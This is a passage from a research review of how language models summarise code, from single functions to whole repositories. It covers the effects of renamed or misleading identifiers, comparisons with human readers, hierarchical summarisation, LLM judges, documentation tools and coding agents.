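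| Whole classes, original names | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Whole classes, renamed | 58.7 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| Single methods, original names | 65.9 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Single methods, renamed | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Contest code, original names | 73.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| Contest code, renamed | 70.1 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

Renaming lowered the class scores by 11 to 29 points but barely changed the contest scores. Llama 4's score on renamed contest code is given as 80.2 in the paper's text, with an average fall across models of under three points, but the table has 78.2 for Llama 4, which makes the average fall 3.4 points.

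Renaming removes little information from contest code, because its variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval. Its algorithms are also easier to recognise. For example, one function makes a string into a palindrome by comparing letters from both ends, and the models summarised it the same way with or without its original names.

GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models being evaluated. With the original names, it rated its own method summaries about ten points higher than the other models' summaries, which might reflect bias towards its own work. But its own scores also fell the most after renaming, so this bias doesn't explain the main result.

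The judge's prompt, as the paper prints it, contains a reference summary and the new summary but not the code, so a line-by-line account of the renamed Minesweeper class could be entirely true and still get a low mark because it doesn't mention the game. The lower scores therefore show that the models lost the program's intent, but do not show that they made false statements. The scores also combine results from different renaming schemes, so they cannot separate the effect of missing names from that of wrong ones.

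A second experiment separated them, but for predicting what a program returns, a task in which names should be irrelevant. On 96 contest programs, the four models' average accuracy was 90.4% with the original names, 87.2% with misleading names, 83.5% with placeholders, 81.1% with terms from an unrelated field and 76.3% with names that looked alike. Because look-alike names reduced accuracy the most, part of the fall may come from confusing one variable with another, which has nothing to do with intent.

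Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names also help models recall memorised answers. To check, they changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 contest programs under their original names, but for only two under misleading names. For Llama 4, the number fell from nine to three.

### Missing names and wrong names

A model that ignores names would perform equally well whether the names were missing or misleading. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly in September, though they used older models. They took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code, and replaced the names defined inside each function with placeholders or with names from an unrelated function.

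The researchers first scored one-sentence summaries by ROUGE-L. Then they gave each model the code with two descriptions, the correct one and the one for the function the names were taken from, and asked which matched the code. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | ROUGE-L, original | ROUGE-L, placeholders | ROUGE-L, borrowed | Correct choice, original | Correct choice, placeholders | Correct choice, borrowed |
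|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18.75 | 14.97 | 12.76 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.28 | 13.71 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 15.94 | 14.55 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 14.44 | 13.73 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The ROUGE-L scores are hard to interpret because removing a name also removes words that the reference summary may contain. When the researchers replaced names with others of similar meaning, GPT-3.5's score fell to 14.08, lower than with placeholders. Similar names should have preserved most of the meaning, so much of that fall probably comes from the changed wording. GPT-3.5 also scored 15.04 on functions whose tokens the researchers had shuffled, about the same as on intact functions with placeholders, so the words in the code are evidently enough for a mediocre ROUGE-L score, even out of order.

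The choice between descriptions is better evidence. Three of the four models did almost as well without meaningful names as with them, so they could match the code's logic to a description. With names borrowed from another function, the same models picked the wrong description for roughly a quarter of the functions. When names and logic conflicted, they often gave the names more weight. Borrowed names also affected the summaries, which were closer to the reference for the function the names came from than to a random reference, though still closest to the correct one.

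Functions also use names defined elsewhere, such as those of library functions, and replacing these directly would break the code. The researchers instead added a line at the start that gave the outside object a new local name, then used that name from there on. Because this line is itself a change, they also made a control version with a similar block of dead code, which has no effect on the result.

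When the code already used placeholders, adding dead code lowered GPT-3.5's summary score from 14.97 to 13.29, and replacing the outside names lowered it only a little further, to 12.73. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 14.44 to 13.68 and then to 13.47. All four models lost more from the dead code than from replacing the outside names. The test probably understates the importance of outside names, because each one still appeared once, in the added line.

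Among the names inside a function, the function's own name mattered most, even though it usually occurs only once. Replacing it alone gave an average ROUGE-L of 16.78, compared with 18.49 for replacing one parameter and 19.03 for replacing one local variable.

Warning the models that names might be unreliable, or telling them to replace the names with placeholders before summarising, recovered only part of the loss. In a separate control, three models had to identify the type of a variable (a number or a list, for example) where the surrounding code settled the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Names therefore seem to influence models most when the code leaves room for interpretation, such as when a model has to decide what a whole function is for.

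### Operators with new meanings

Programming languages have familiar patterns, such as `+` meaning addition. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can set these patterns aside, using a benchmark first released in October 2025. Each of the 11 models received programs in a small C-like language, with formal rules for what each symbol does, and had to give the variables' final values.

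One version changed the rules to swap the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced the operators and keywords with characters from an ancient Caucasian script. The swapped operators are like misleading names, and the unfamiliar characters are like placeholders. Most of the models could match individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation.

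On short programs written by people, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 100% under the normal rules, 84% with unfamiliar characters and 41% with swapped operators. For most other models, scores fell in the same order. The next table shows the two strongest models' scores on programs of three sizes, with the rules written in one of the study's two notations.

| Programs | Median lines | Model | Normal rules | Unfamiliar characters | Swapped operators |
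|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Written by people | 19 | GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | GPT-5-mini | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 49% | 26% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | GPT-5-mini | 51% | 23% | 14% |

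Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, could set aside the operators' usual meanings on short programs, so the paper's title is too sweeping for that model. But swapping the operators lowered its score by 3 points on the shortest programs, 9 on the medium ones and 43 on the longest. This decline could happen even if models do not rely more on habit as programs grow, because a model that fails to apply the new rule once in every few hundred operations will usually get through a short program and often fail on a long one. As in other tests that require an exact answer, the decline is probably steeper than it would be for summaries.

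### Whether people would do any better

Human readers use names too, which is why programmers choose them carefully. Someone who saw only `method1(var1, var2)` couldn't tell that the function, originally called `count_above`, deals with prices. A model's lower score after renaming may therefore result only from the missing information, so it doesn't show that the model fails to understand code.

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of short functions. The students got 40.5% right with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. They took 140 seconds on average with the unaltered code and about a minute longer after any of the changes. The study probably understates the effect on accuracy, because the researchers had already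 renamed every function to `myFunct` in the unaltered version.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small models. Averaged over 21 prompts, only two models got more than a quarter of the answers right. The better one, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The other, SmolLM3, followed the same pattern. Misleading names lowered these two models' scores by 11 or 12 points, compared with about 2 points for the students.

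The most experienced students improved with misleading names, from 40.5% to 55.6%, while neither of these two models did. That comparison uses a few dozen answers per version at most, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which misleading cues gave human readers a false first impression. Such cues probably mislead both people and models, but to different degrees.

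A model can also understand the code and still pass on a wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) planted false names in two JavaScript programs and gave the programs to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Claude corrected the names every time when the code was readable, but kept them in all 13 standard runs when it had to reconstruct scrambled code.

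In 15 of 17 runs on one of the programs, Claude's comments or prose described the operation correctly while its code kept the false name. For example, a variable called `attraction` appeared beside a comment about the strength of a repulsive force. Asking Claude to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs, but asking it to write a fresh implementation mostly solved the problem. One person designed, ran and scored these tests, without blinding, and they cover only two programs. They suggest that a wrong name in a model's output doesn't always mean the model misread the logic.

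GPT-5.2's success in noticing planted bugs also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, because the edited functions had kept their original names.

### Why the reliance could matter more in larger programs

Relying on names and familiar patterns could make a model's summaries worse in at least three ways as programs grow. Researchers have tested parts of each, mostly in tasks other than summarisation.

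A short function often implements a well-known algorithm, and models can recognise many of these without names. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), the share of algorithm implementations that models found fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points when names were removed. Their identifications also became more precise, possibly because names such as `sort` could no longer mislead them. But a large application combines algorithms with business rules in ways that textbooks don't cover, so a model has to rely more on names to work out its purpose.

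The scores from Le and colleagues fit this idea. Renaming lowered each of the four models' scores more on whole classes than on single methods, by an average of 18.6 points compared with 10.0. With the original names, however, the models scored much higher on classes than on methods, so size alone did not lower their scores. Class summaries may also depend more on intent than method summaries do, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of size.

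**Project-specific names.** A model has seen the word "heap" in many programs, but it may never have seen a type that one company invented. It needs the type's definition to interpret the name, and that definition is often in another file. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, offers some evidence of this. Hiding the names reduced search accuracy for every model, most of all on complex functions that call helper functions, and the models then needed the helpers' definitions to work out what the main function does.

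Context can partly make up for lost names. In *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), which tested models on 175,864 obfuscated methods, they suggested the most suitable names when they saw the surrounding class and the methods that the code calls directly. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that coding agents fixed fewer software issues after changes to a repository's naming structure. Reorganising files or rewriting implementation patterns reduced performance less, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The researchers attribute part of the agents' normal success to familiarity with these public projects, which they would not have with a private project. None of the three experiments measured summaries.

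**One misleading label among many parts.** Suppose that 1% of the names in a project are misleading and a model follows a misleading name half the time. Each part that the summary describes then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong for this reason. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a summary that covers k parts is

1 − 0.995^k

The chance that a summary contains at least one false statement is about 5% for 10 parts and 39% for 100. A longer summary is therefore more likely to contain an error, even though each statement is equally reliable. A one-sentence summary of the project would mostly avoid this problem by leaving the parts out.

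A single name in a program can mislead a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour by experiment, includes a JavaScript function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max` and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 5)` returns a value between 5 and 15, not between 5 and 10. The model described the range wrongly about 87% of the time when the function was in a longer program and about 93% of the time when it stood alone. Adding a comment that explained the calculation reduced the error rate only to 73%, and asking the model to look for bugs reduced it to 43%.

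The surrounding code made little difference here, which supports the assumption that a misleading label has about the same effect in small and large programs, though the evidence comes from one function and one model. The error rate per statement would rise with size only if mistakes spread, as when a model misjudges one badly named method and then misdescribes every method that calls it. This seems likely in large codebases, where a model often sees a call without the code behind it, but there appears to be no published experiment comparing summaries of programs of different sizes that each contain one misleading name.

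## Summarising files, modules and whole repositories

A 150-word summary of a 60-line program has 2.5 words for each line. At the same length, a summary of a 6,000-line program has one word for every 40 lines, and a summary of a 380,000-line repository, the average size in a 2026 benchmark of popular projects, has about one word for every 2,500 lines. At this scale a model has to leave out almost everything, and the quality of the summary depends mostly on what the model keeps.

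No single summary suits every reader. Someone new to a project wants to know its main parts and how they fit together, while someone looking for a bug wants to know, for example, that `get_min` returns the wrong item, a detail that a good overview would leave out.

### What models leave out of a file summary

Models start leaving things out of their summaries well before the code reaches the size of a repository. Dhulshette, Shah and Kulkarni (2025), in *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs*, counted omissions in summaries of a small Java telecom application with 122 classes, 762 functions and 704 variables. They gave two models the complete source files and read all the summaries by hand. They counted a function as covered if the summary gave even part of its purpose.

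| Model | Functions missed | Variables missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | about 11% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 11% |

The context window does not explain this, because Llama-3.2 accepts 128,000 tokens and the average class has only about six functions. Long files did cause particular trouble, though, and Llama-3.2 left out many of the functions in one file that had 124.

The count gives the same weight to a trivial function that returns a stored value as to one that calculates a customer's bill, so some of the omissions were probably sensible. It also does not measure whether the descriptions were accurate. The figures date from January 2025, and there seems to be no similar count for newer models.

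### Whole code, reduced code and hierarchical summaries

Sun and colleagues compared three strategies for large units, using ten well-known Java projects:

1. Whole code: the prompt contains every line of the file or module.
2. Reduced code: software first deletes the bodies of the methods and keeps the class names, the fields and the first line of each method.
3. Hierarchical summarisation: the model summarises each small unit in a separate prompt, then writes the final summary from those summaries.

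The reduced version of a heap class might look like this in Python:

```python
class MinHeap:
    items: list

    def add(self, item): ...
    def get_min(self): ...
    def remove_min(self): ...
```

A model can write a fair summary of the class's purpose from this reduced code. But if somebody edits `get_min` to return the last item, the reduced code stays the same, and so will the summary. Reduced code is therefore mostly useful for describing what a program is meant to do.

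With hierarchical summarisation, the model reads every line of code once but never all of it together, and its last prompt contains no code. This strategy also uses the most tokens in total, because the model reads its own summaries as well as the code.

Dhulshette and colleagues used a finer version of the hierarchical strategy. A parser splits each file into functions, constructors, variables and other parts, and each kind of part has its own prompt. For a function, for example, the model is prompted to describe the inputs, outputs, workflow and side effects. The model then writes a file summary from these descriptions, and a package summary from the file summaries alone.

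The researchers say this avoids the omissions they counted, since every function gets a summary. That is true of the individual summaries, but the file summary is again a short text on the file's role, main functions and purpose, and they don't report a count of its omissions.

Adding a description of the telecom industry and of the application to the file prompt raised the scores that an LLM judge gave Llama-3.2's summaries, from 0.57 to 0.64 for using the right business terms and from 0.87 to 0.90 for completeness. The gains are modest but useful, because code rarely explains why a business needs it.

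### Files: whole code did best

For the file experiment, Sun and colleagues took 20 files from each project. Three models summarised all 200 files using two versions of the hierarchical strategy. One version summarised each method separately, and the other summarised groups of methods that call one another. Five volunteers, each with over three years of professional experience, rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

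| Model | Whole code | Reduced code | Hierarchical, by method | Hierarchical, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.74 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.47 | 3.30 | 3.45 | 3.24 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 4.19 | 3.28 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Average | 4.46 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.17 |

Summaries made from whole code scored highest with every model, by about a point. Reduced code used about 75% fewer tokens but lowered GPT-4's rating by 23%, so it may be reasonable when the budget is tight. Hierarchical summarisation cost more than the other strategies and gave worse summaries than whole code.

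These files all fit in CodeGemma's window of 8,000 tokens, or perhaps 800 lines. The result is good evidence that splitting a file is a mistake when the file fits comfortably into the prompt, but it may not apply to files of many thousands of lines.

### Modules: hierarchical summaries did best

The order reversed for modules. Sun and colleagues treated each Java package as a module and chose five from every project. The volunteers rated only the 17 modules with at most ten files, because larger ones would have taken too long to read.

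Given a module's whole code, the two smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, even when the prompt fitted into their context windows. CodeGemma repeated spaces or closing brackets, and CodeLlama wrote Python code unrelated to the module. This happened on seven modules, so the researchers also calculated the averages without those seven.

| Model | Whole, 17 modules | Reduced, 17 modules | Hierarchical, 17 modules | Whole, 10 modules | Reduced, 10 modules | Hierarchical, 10 modules |
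|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.71 | 2.65 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.00 | 3.29 | 3.60 | 3.31 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 2.57 | 3.67 | 3.87 | 3.66 | 3.60 | 3.94 |
| Average | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.18 | 3.51 |

Excluding nonsense shrinks the gap between whole code and hierarchical summaries from 0.76 to 0.30 points. The remaining advantage is similar for all three models, at 0.28 to 0.34 points. The reported p-values overstate its certainty, because the tests appear to count five volunteers' ratings of the same summary as separate evidence.

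GPT-4 wrote the best file summaries but the worst module summaries. Its median module summary was only 346 characters long, about 55 words, compared with 995 characters for CodeGemma and 1,836 for CodeLlama. The smaller models described a module's parts and uses under separate headings, and the volunteers evidently wanted that detail. Asking for a specific length might have changed the ranking.

The best strategy's average rating fell from 4.46 on files to 3.51 on modules. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the volunteers judged different kinds of summary and may have expected different things from them. The module summaries also did not necessarily contain more false statements, because the rating scale combines accuracy with completeness and clarity.

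### Why long prompts cause trouble

The nonsense came from small models released in 2023 and 2024, but long prompts also make stronger models less accurate. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions and bug-fixing tasks built from real GitHub issues, with prompts of up to a million tokens. The paper reports that scores fell as prompts grew longer, for example from 29% to 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70.2% to 40% for Qwen2.5. The 3% is presumably for bug fixing, since the questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%.

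Failure to find the relevant lines cannot be the only problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on problems in mathematics, question answering and writing code. Each prompt began with everything needed to solve the problem and ended with the question, with irrelevant text in between. The models could reproduce the needed material word for word, yet they solved fewer problems as the irrelevant text grew.

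The effect of longer context varies between models. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that on LongCodeBench's questions, some models got much worse beyond a certain length while others held up better. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models predicted a program's output with either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved repository code. The longer context raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B from 36.0% to 40.3% but lowered that of its coding version from 40.4% to 37.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, also did slightly worse with the longer context.

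Only a small part of the prompt matters in these tests, whereas a model summarising a module has to weigh hundreds of functions against one another, and most of the code matters a little. None of the four experiments measures that directly, so they make a decline in summary quality plausible but don't show how large it is.

### GPT-4 as a judge of large modules

People cannot read hundreds of files for every summary, so Sun and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could rate summaries instead. GPT-4 gave file summaries lower ratings than the volunteers did, averaging 2.87 against 3.59, but ranked the strategies in nearly the same order. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.62 to 0.72 for each model's summaries, but only 0.19 for summaries written from whole code. The volunteers tended to give a 5 to any summary that described the file precisely, while GPT-4 took marks off for small flaws,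 such as having three sentences.

For modules, they tried three versions of the judge, which read the whole code, the reduced code, or only summaries of the module's files. All three rated GPT-4's summaries much higher than the volunteers did. This is stronger evidence of self-preference than the studies of single functions found, but the judge could also have been favouring short summaries, because GPT-4's module summaries were by far the shortest and the judge had also marked down long file summaries.

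The judges also exaggerated the difference between strategies. The volunteers rated CodeLlama's hierarchical summaries 0.60 points higher than its whole-code summaries, but the judge that read file summaries rated them 2.66 points higher. This judge may score hierarchical summaries higher because they are made from the same kind of text that it reads. But the judge that read the whole code also rated them 2.19 points higher, so this can't be the full explanation.

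Sun and colleagues nevertheless used the file-summary judge for the 33 larger modules, because the whole-code judge failed on seven of the 50 modules and the file-summary judge on only one. The next table compares its average ratings for small and large modules.

| Summaries by | 17 small modules | 33 large modules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all strategies | 4.17 | 4.11 |
| CodeLlama, whole code | 2.21 | 1.56 |
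| CodeLlama, hierarchical | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| CodeGemma, whole code | 2.39 | 1.35 |
| CodeGemma, hierarchical | 4.20 | 3.51 |

Ratings fell as code size grew, even for hierarchical summaries, though with CodeGemma they fell less than for summaries made from the whole code. Ratings of GPT-4's summaries hardly fell, possibly because its 128,000-token window was large enough, or because the judge was also GPT-4 and was not given the code. A judge that reads only file summaries will miss any mistakes in them.

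### How mistakes move up and connections disappear

A false statement in a low-level summary can carry over into the summaries written from it. Suppose a file summary describes the heap's `get_min` as returning the smallest item, although an edit has made it return the last. Another file runs jobs in the order the heap supplies them. A module summary written from the two file summaries will probably describe the module as running the most urgent job first. This is false, but the prompt for the module summary contains no code that would reveal the error.

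When summaries are built up from methods to files, then modules, then the whole repository, each step drops most of the details and, with them, many of the errors. If each step keeps a fifth of the details, 0.8% remain at the end. A wrong default value will rarely be among them, but a wrong idea of what a class is for is more likely to remain, because each summary is meant to state the code's purpose. Higher-level summaries may therefore contain fewer false statements than the summaries they are built from, but the remaining ones would be more serious. No published count appears to confirm this.

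Connections between files are easier to lose. When a model summarises one file alone, it sees a call to a function in another file but not what that function does. It may guess the function's purpose from its name or not mention the call. The module summariser then receives two summaries that don't refer to each other, and it has no code to reconstruct the link from.

Newer systems process code in order of dependency, describing each function before the code that calls it. They also put the definitions of called functions into the prompt, or keep a register of finished descriptions so that one can link to another.

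### Adding class and repository context to a function summary

Missing context also affects summaries of functions. In *Code Summarization Beyond Function Level*, Makharev and Ivanov (2025) gave five open models different amounts of surrounding code. With the smallest, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, BLEU was 3.8 for the function alone, 9.0 with the rest of its class and 10.5 with a skeleton of the class. The researchers think the full class scored lower than the skeleton because it contained too much irrelevant material. But the skeleton may have helped by showing the model how to word its answer, since it includes descriptions of the class and its methods, and the reference summaries came from descriptions of the same kind. Ten examples and no class context gave 11.7.

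Fragments of the repository helped little without examples, and even with examples their effect depended on the model. Adding twelve fragments to two examples raised DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's BLEU from 3.3 to 9.7. Adding fifty fragments to ten examples lowered StarCoder2's BLEU from 7.1 to 2.7 and its ROUGE-L from 38 to 19.

These are overlap scores, so they show that context changes what a model writes, but not whether it makes the summary more accurate. The test described below, which uses questions to be answered from the documentation, gives clearer evidence on accuracy.

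### Tools that document a whole repository

*Agent4cs* works upwards through a project's folders with three agents. The first writes a folder's summary from the summaries of its subfolders. The second extracts keywords from the level below the subfolders, so that some detail can reach the folder's summary without passing through the subfolder summaries. The third criticises the draft, and the first revises it.

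The researchers measured how similar each folder's summary was to its subfolders' summaries, and how many of the subfolders' keywords it repeated. Both scores fell by 10% to 20% from the deepest folders to the top. The six repositories have between 7 and 13 levels, and only one has levels 11 to 13, so scores at the deepest levels come from fewer projects than scores near the top. But both scores also fell across the seven levels that all six share. With GPT-5, similarity fell from 0.81 at level 7 to 0.70 at the top, and keyword coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

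Compression is the likely reason. The larger models mostly wrote about 200 words for a folder at any level, however many files were below it. Qwen3-8B wrote over 800 words, so it covered more keywords, averaging 0.87 against 0.81 for GPT-5.

The three agents improved average similarity for five of the seven models. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.74 with the better of two simpler methods to 0.79. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the simpler methods did better. Neither score uses the code, however. A false statement repeated at every level would raise the similarity, and a good overview might reasonably drop most of the keywords.

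Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, describe a tool that writes longer documentation with diagrams. It works in these steps:

1. A parser finds the functions and classes and records which depend on which.
2. The tool identifies the entry points, where a user or another program starts, and divides the code into a tree of modules by feature.
3. An agent documents each module at the bottom of the tree, with access to its source code and the dependency records. If the module is too complex, the agent passes parts of it to other agents.
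4. When an agent meets code from another module, it adds a link to that module's page.
5. A model writes the pages for higher modules from the pages below them, ending with an overview of the repository.

To score the generated documentation, the researchers had models turn each project's official documentation into a weighted checklist. Three judge models then decided whether the generated version met each item. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote CodeWiki's text. The main competitor was DeepWiki, a widely used commercial tool.

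| Repository | Main language | Lines of code | CodeWiki | DeepWiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Agents | C# | 86,106 | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| Logstash | Java | 117,485 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 124,576 | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 136,302 | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Electron | C++ | 184,234 | 42.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands | Python | 229,909 | 82.5% | 73.0% |
| Wazuh | C | 1,446,730 | 64.2% | 68.7% |

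CodeWiki averaged 68.8% and DeepWiki 64.1%. CodeWiki's score had almost no rank correlation with lines of code (−0.04), and the largest repository scored higher than two much smaller ones. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the programming language matters more than size, and that pointers and manual memory management make C and C++ harder to document. But with only one repository per language, the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the project.

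The checklist also makes this a test of coverage. The judges received the documentation and the checklist but not the code, so a false paragraph on the right topic could pass. A longer document has more room to mention each topic, so the scores may not reflect the information lost when a summary's length is fixed.

*Remember Your Trace* (2026) describes MemDocAgent, an agent that uses memory to keep a repository's documentation consistent. The paper evaluates it on 20 Python repositories, partly by having two models write code from the documentation, which is similar to the round-trip test.

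### Testing documentation by asking questions of it

*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested documentation by how well a model could answer questions with it. The questions were about features that programmers had added to 12 Python projects. For each feature, the model had to say whether the project has it, identify the files that implement it, and fill in the missing technical details in a description of it.

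The model answering the questions received only the passages of documentation most similar to the question, up to a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and did not see the repository. The researchers used 480 of these features. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the documentation for every tool except DeepWiki, which does not let users choose the model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the highest limit. Guessing would score 50% on the first question. The score for files, F1, penalises both missed and wrongly named files.

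| Documentation | What it describes | Feature exists | Files | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.6% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepWiki | Modules | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| AutoDoc | Files and folders | 60.8% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| Claude without context | Functions and classes | 60.9% | 63.2% | 27.9% |
| DocAgent | Functions and classes | 63.1% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Written by the developers | Mixed | 63.0% | 68.2% | 28.1% |
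| RepoAgent | Functions and classes | 69.5% | 71.1% | 30.1% |
| RepoAgent plus source code | Functions and classes | 76.3% | 80.4% | 31.3% |

RepoAgent puts information from a graph of the whole repository's dependencies into the prompt. In DocAgent, one agent searches for context, while the plain Claude prompt includes none. All three use the same model to document individual functions and classes, so their scores are good evidence that information about connections in the code improves the descriptions. The scores also suggest that searching for context misses some of it.

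For example, one feature of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, depends on functions in three files. RepoAgent's description of one class explained a concept defined in another file. The model filled all four blanks correctly with this documentation, but none with the descriptions written without context. An LLM judge gave both sets of documentation 5 out of 5.

DeepWiki did worst here but came a close second in CodeWiki's test. The two results are compatible because CodeWiki's checklist gives credit for an overview of the main topics, while this test covers specifics that an overview leaves out. The better tool therefore depends on which kind of question a reader expects to ask.

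Scores for details are low throughout, partly because an answer counts only if its wording matches the reference exactly. Allowing small spelling differences raised the scores by two to four points, but answers in different words still failed, so the true share of correct details is probably higher than 30%.

Replacing half of the documentation with source code, within the same token limit, improved all three scores. Wang and colleagues did not test source code alone, so it is unclear how much the documentation contributed to that result.

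They also gave documentation to SWE-Agent, a tool that fixes software issues. It solved 43.9% of 57 issues without documentation and 52.6% with RepoAgent's, which the paper describes as a 20% improvement. The difference is five issues, which could easily be due to chance. But the four tools ranked in nearly the same order as on the questions, with DocAgent and AutoDoc tied.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model rebuilds code from its documentation alone. The researchers tried documentation from OpenWiki, an open-source tool that writes an overview, usage examples and a list of functions for human readers. In one project, OpenWiki left out a class attribute that the code relies on, and the rebuilt code failed. Accurate documentation of what code does can also mislead a reader who needs to know what it is meant to do. In another project, OpenWiki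 correctly described code whose behaviour depended on the order of operations, but the task required code whose behaviour did not. The agent copied the faulty behaviour and failed, as it did with no documentation.

### Agents that search, read and run code

The tools above write documentation in advance, whereas a coding agent can explore a repository when somebody asks about it. The agent does not have to fit the project into one prompt, but it has to choose which files to open and may answer without opening the right one.

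*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues) tested this in August 2026 with 20 models. It used 500 questions that developers had asked in the GitHub discussions of 50 projects, such as how a component behaves or which setting to change. The projects average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines. All the models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which let them move through files, search for names and trace references.

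Each question has a checklist drawn from the answer the developers accepted. Nine of the ten points are for specific facts, and the tenth is for clarity. An answer loses the clarity point if the judge finds severe fabrication or incoherence.

| Model | Facts | Clarity | Answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 78.2% | 27.2% |
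| GPT-5.4 | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| GLM-5 | 52.9% | 72.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 70.9% | 21.2% |

GPT-5.2 came first with 62.7% when the clarity point was included. Yang and colleagues emphasise that models were clearer than they were correct, but the clarity point is a single pass or fail and much easier to earn than the full set of facts. It is more worrying that even GPT-5.2 lost the clarity point on 15% of its answers.

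The models also tended to propose changes to the code when the question needed only an explanation. In one example, a user needed a small change to a configuration file, but the model suggested rewriting the project's core logic. This failure differs from a false summary, though it can come from the same gap in understanding.

The scores probably understate accuracy somewhat, because a correct answer can lose points for differing from the accepted one, and the accepted answer may emphasise something the question did not ask for. Overall ratings are not a better alternative. In a smaller comparison, a judge's overall ratings gave GPT-5.2's answers 91.3%, against 76.3% with the checklist, and varied more between runs.

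The 20 models averaged 53.8% on questions about a project's architecture and 51.2% on questions about implementation details, so the two types were about equally hard. This doesn't fit a simple decline with scale or a simple advantage for overviews. But every question required knowledge of a large repository, so the benchmark has no small-scale questions for comparison.

An agent that can run code has a further advantage over one that only searches and reads. It can start the SkyWalking health checker, make a service fail, and check the program's output, instead of working out the behaviour from several files. The agents that Balepur and colleagues tested stayed accurate on most tasks as the code grew, because they could write short scripts. Using such scripts, GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.5, which had no tools, on the biggest tasks, except those with long lists of instructions.

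Agents with tools still had to understand the code. As the code grew, they spent more effort on reading and analysing it in three of the four kinds of task, but more on editing in only one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, success was negatively correlated with the number of calls to read or analyse code (−0.20) and with the number of lines edited (−0.16). Both correlations are weak, so other factors explain most of what makes an issue hard. In the comparison of two similar classes, where the agents did get worse as the code grew, leaving the variable names unchanged helped them more than removing any other alteration, which suggests that they still rely on names.

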